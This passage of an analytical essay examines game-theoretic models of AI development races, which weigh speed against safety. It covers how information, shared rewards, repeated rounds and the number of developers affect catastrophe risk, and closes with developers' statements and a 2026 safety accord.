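With α = 1, the expected value is the chance that the first AI is friendly, whoever builds it. The team raises that chance from 26% to about 29% by cutting its own safety from 80% to 57.5%. Under the printed rule, the team would keep its safety at 80%, because q − p is 0.7.

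The printed rule can also fail in the other direction. A team with p = 0.3 and q = 0.6 meets it, although its chance of winning is already above a quarter. Because q falls and p rises as the team speeds up, it keeps meeting the rule until it reaches the rival's allocation. If ρ is again 0.25, following the rule that far lowers the chance of a friendly AI from 28.5% to 15%.

A careful team gains by going only part of the way because it does good only when it wins with a safer AI than the rival's. If f is its chance of winning, its expected value is

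v = ρq + f·(s₁ − ρq)

The first term is what the rival would deliver anyway. The second is the team's contribution, which is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage. At the start, the advantage is large but the team rarely wins. If the team copies the rival, it wins half the time but has no advantage. One factor rises linearly while the other falls linearly to zero, so their product is proportional to f·(1/2 − f), which is largest at f = 1/4. The commenter recognised this as a general rule that, with a limited budget and constant prices, spending equal amounts on two factors maximises their product.

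The threshold is independent of ρ only because α is 1. A team that sees no value in its rival's success (α = 0) goes further, to a 32% chance of winning in the example, but also stops well short of copying the rival. The straight lines also matter, and rk warned that the details of this case are sensitive to the exact figures and forms of the equations.

The 25% threshold is half of the 50% chance the team would have if it copied its rival. Likewise, a better-resourced team that would win 80% of the time by copying should stop speeding up once its chance of winning reaches 40%, and shouldn't speed up at all if its chance is already higher. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar situation between states, which they call Subversion. The leading state pauses because it is likely to win and fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because the leader's caution gives it an opening.

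All of this assumes the team is right about its rival. If the rival's AI in the example also had an 80% chance of being friendly, the team's move to a 25% chance of winning would lower the overall chance of a friendly AI from 80% to about 74%. That loss is larger than the gain of about 3 percentage points when the rival is reckless.

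## How well does the argument hold up against objections, later models and real developers?

A week after rk's post appeared, Rohin Shah summarised it in issue 33 of the Alignment Newsletter and used it to explain the 2013 paper's claim that information raises the risk, a connection rk had not made. The claim had puzzled Shah. Armstrong and colleagues had attributed it to the risks that a leader takes to stay ahead of a close second. Shah accepted that explanation but found rk's cliff more satisfying, because ignorance smooths out the cliff and so makes the race safer.

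Shah thought that real races mostly lack such a cliff, because nobody can be sure who will win and a developer that comes second can probably still capture a lot of value. If so, it probably does no harm for teams to learn a little more about each other. Shah added that the models are very simplistic, and that he mainly uses them to reach qualitative conclusions that his intuition agrees with in hindsight. rk agreed and described hindsight intuition as the best indicator of a mathematical mistake, although it had not revealed the mistake in the reckless-rival case.

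### Testing Shah's explanation

Suppose two teams have low enmity (e = 0.2) and capability matters little (µ = 0.2). Under the 2013 formulas, the risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, 89% if each knows only its own, and 67% if both capabilities are public. The public race is safer than the one where each team knows only its own capability, even though only the public race has a cliff.

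The ratio f′/f in rk's inequality, the relative increase in the chance of winning, explains these figures better than the cliff does. Here is what a cut of one percentage point does at the equilibrium of each smooth race:

| Team | Chance of winning | Chance of friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Knows no capabilities | 50% → about 55% | 50% → 49% |
| Knows only that its own capability is average (0.1) | 50% → 80% | 8.3% → 7.3% |
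| Knows only that its own capability is low (0.02) | 10% → 40% | 1.7% → 0.7% |

In every row, the relative fall in friendliness is about a fifth of the relative rise in the chance of winning, which is the ratio at which a team with an enmity of 0.2 stops cutting safety. The informed teams reach that ratio only after giving up almost all their safety.

This happens because teams that know their own capability use most of any advantage to be safer. Capabilities span a range of 0.2, but the teams' scores end up within about 0.03 of each other, so a team can overtake many possible rivals with a tiny cut in safety. A weak team also starts with a small chance of winning, so the same gain in that chance is relatively larger.

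With full enmity and µ = 0.2, even two teams that know nothing face a 90% risk of disaster.

Shah's conclusion therefore holds up better than his explanation. In the example with low enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 89% when each team learns its own capability, although this creates no cliff. Letting the teams see each other's capabilities as well creates a cliff but lowers the risk to 67%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who added luck to the 2013 model, found a similar pattern. They prove that total ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge. Public knowledge has mixed effects, because teams that discover a wide gap feel less pressure to cut safety, while teams that discover a narrow one cut it sharply. In their simulation with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if a 0.1 lead in score wins less than about 65% of the time, and riskier if it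 wins more often. So uncertainty about the winner does favour openness, as Shah expected, but here there has to be a lot of it. The threshold depends on µ and e. At µ = e = 0.2, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge even if the higher score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a belief that Soviet boasting encouraged. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, was a public demonstration in a close race, and it pushed the United States to speed up a programme it had not treated as urgent. Both cases were chosen to fit the theory, so they are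 weak evidence for it. The missile case also involves a false belief, whereas teams in the model are uncertain but never deceived.

### Does it help if second place pays?

Shah's other reason was that a runner-up can still capture value. In rk's model, this raises α, the relative value of a rival's success. But where there is a cliff, safety collapses for equally safe teams at any α below 1. The cliff disappears only if finishing just behind is worth almost as much as finishing just ahead. This could happen if each developer's market share depended smoothly on how good its AI was. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a contest formula this way, dividing a prize into shares instead of picking one winner.

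Sharing the market also adds a risk that rk's model leaves out. If several developers deploy powerful AI, any of them can cause the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that the loser's precautions count too. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. If both states' safety counts equally and neither knows its own or the other's capability, this change halves safety at full enmity but reduces it by only a tenth at an enmity of 0.2. With µ = 1 and no luck, the risk of disaster at full enmity rises from 50% to 75%.

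### Races with many rounds

A commenter on rk's post thought most of the pressure comes from the rewards for a slightly stronger AI, long before anyone reaches the final prize. A company with nothing profitable to show can't pay for a team of 100 researchers. The commenter proposed a game with hundreds of rounds, in which players receive resources and power each round in proportion to their total investment in capabilities.

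This objection is to rk's assumption that each player's resources are fixed. If spending on capabilities brings in money, a lab's choice today affects how much it can spend on safety later. A lab that devotes 10% of its budget to safety spends as much on safety as a rival that devotes 20% of a budget half the size. So even a lab that cares a great deal about safety could have a reason to put growth first.

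rk agreed that this was an important case. The post's analysis might still matter, rk replied, for actors that can shape the rewards. Google might be able to steer its divisions while staying profitable, and a government could change how closely it oversees technology companies. rk also suggested that a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from ordinary to extremely capable AI, might be safer if developers knew it was coming. The reply doesn't spell out why, but a fast takeoff would leave fewer rounds in which an early lead could grow.

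In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion about speed. In their model, the faster developer in each round earns a small benefit, and the first to complete every round wins a large prize. Unsafe developers work faster and avoid the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

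In a short race the final prize matters most, and unsafe development spreads unless setbacks are very likely. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, two unsafe developers share the prize sooner than two safe ones would. Each then earns 1.5 times as much per round as a developer in a safe pair, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback, so both would do better to be safe once the probability of a setback exceeds a third. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so unsafe behaviour still spreads at probabilities up to about 78%. In a long race the benefits earned in each round outweigh the distant prize, and safe strategies take over at lower setback probabilities than in a short race.

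Han and colleagues' model includes repeated rewards, but a developer's earnings in one round don't make it faster in the next. The model therefore leaves out the compounding that worried the commenter, and doesn't settle the disagreement with rk. In its main version, the setback also falls only on the unsafe developer, although Han and colleagues report that sharing the setback doesn't change their results.

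*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends all profits.

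Suppose profit grows at a rate of 2 per unit of a firm's own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 per unit of its rival's, and safety advances at half of top speed. If both firms slow down to the pace of safety, the growth rate of their profits falls by 0.5. If only one does, its own growth rate falls by 1. These two numbers turn out to be the boundaries between three kinds of race, here with a constant hazard rate (the rate at which disaster strikes while the leader is ahead of safety):

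| Hazard rate | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not a permanent slow pace |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or a slow pace |
| Above 1 | A slow pace, but not permanent racing |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer the slow pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In the paper's example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if the rival keeps racing regardless. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races.

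rk's inequality can't distinguish these two outcomes, because it holds the rival's choice fixed.

In the 2013 model each team moves once, so knowing a rival's capability can only help a team decide how much risk to take. When firms can react, seeing a rival's progress also lets them punish cheating. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it. A longer delay before rivals see its progress lets a firm build a larger lead in secret, which makes a slow pace harder to sustain. With the hazard rate of 0.75 and discount rate of 3 used above, their formula allows a delay of about 0.27 units of time. In that time a racing firm could gain enough capability to raise its profits by about 70%, if its rival's capability stayed the same.

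*Racing to Ruin* models firms that can stop developing for good, but each is unsure whether its rival would ever stop. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. When firms trust each other only moderately, faster monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, though a further increase in speed restores it.

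These results support Shah's conclusion more strongly than his own argument did, at least for information about what rivals are doing. The exception in *Racing to Ruin* shows that a partial increase in transparency can still backfire.

### More than two developers

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the same choice between speed and safety as rk, but work out what happens when every firm responds to the others. They find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster.

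Giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's account of the research, explains that when there are few competitors, more resources can let each spend more on both safety and speed. rk's model can't address this because it only considers how a team divides a fixed budget.

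When there are enough firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This can't happen in rk's model, because one of the two players always deploys AGI and a world without it is not a possible outcome.

Gan separates two reasons why three labs race: they compete for a commercial prize, which is the incentive rk analysed, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's model every lab creates danger while developing its AI, whereas in rk's only the winner's AI can do harm.

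In Gan's baseline, racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common limit on research would extend it to 69 months. The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk if full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and about 44% if it carries a 25% risk. Both figures are averages, because the contest's share depends on which of the two causes is removed first. In this calibration, rk's mechanism explains roughly half of the added risk.

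Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are fairly hopeful that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only part of the way, and with other ways of dividing the prize they might not slow down at all.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also provides some evidence about how people respond to a rival. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. The researchers predicted that people would be more careful when unsafe play could build up to a 90% chance of a setback than when the maximum was 60%. They found no significant difference, and participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

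In the fullest statistical model, an unsafe last move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80% in the reference case. The researchers ran this analysis only after their original predictions failed, so the result needs to be replicated. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the participant who took the risk, whereas the disaster rk considers hurts everyone. Still, the result fits poorly with a theory in which developers weigh the risk carefully and take the rival's behaviour as given.

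### What real developers face

Shah's expectation that several developers would share the rewards has some support. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reports early signs of competition in large language models. The models have kept improving, their prices have fallen, and the technological lead has been "repeatedly contested". But the OECD also warns of structural risks to competition elsewhere in the AI industry, so this competition doesn't guarantee that the market will stay open.

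If the lead keeps changing hands, no single win is final, which weakens the incentive to be first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, made the related point that companies entering a market late can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and sometimes do better as a result. If being first brings little advantage in AI, a race to the bottom is less likely.

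They also warned that AI development might be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Companies in such a race still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gaps between them are small. Evidence that the lead is contested suggests small gaps, so it strengthens the case for constant pressure even though it weakens the case for a winner-takes-all race.

Leading developers have said they would slow down if others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," according to *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September 2026, Amodei publicly called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research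 could catch up. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

These statements fit the middle range of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms would rather slow down together but won't do it alone. They are weak evidence of what the companies would do, since a company can say this without having to slow down. Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead. Bueno de Mesquita suggests another self-interested motive for supporting a common rule, which is that it would relieve each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

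The companies have signed something narrower. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes it as a voluntary commitment to four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Its audits could still reduce the danger by making labs put more effort into safety. But requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to about 54%, while a common limit on capability research would lower it to about 4%.
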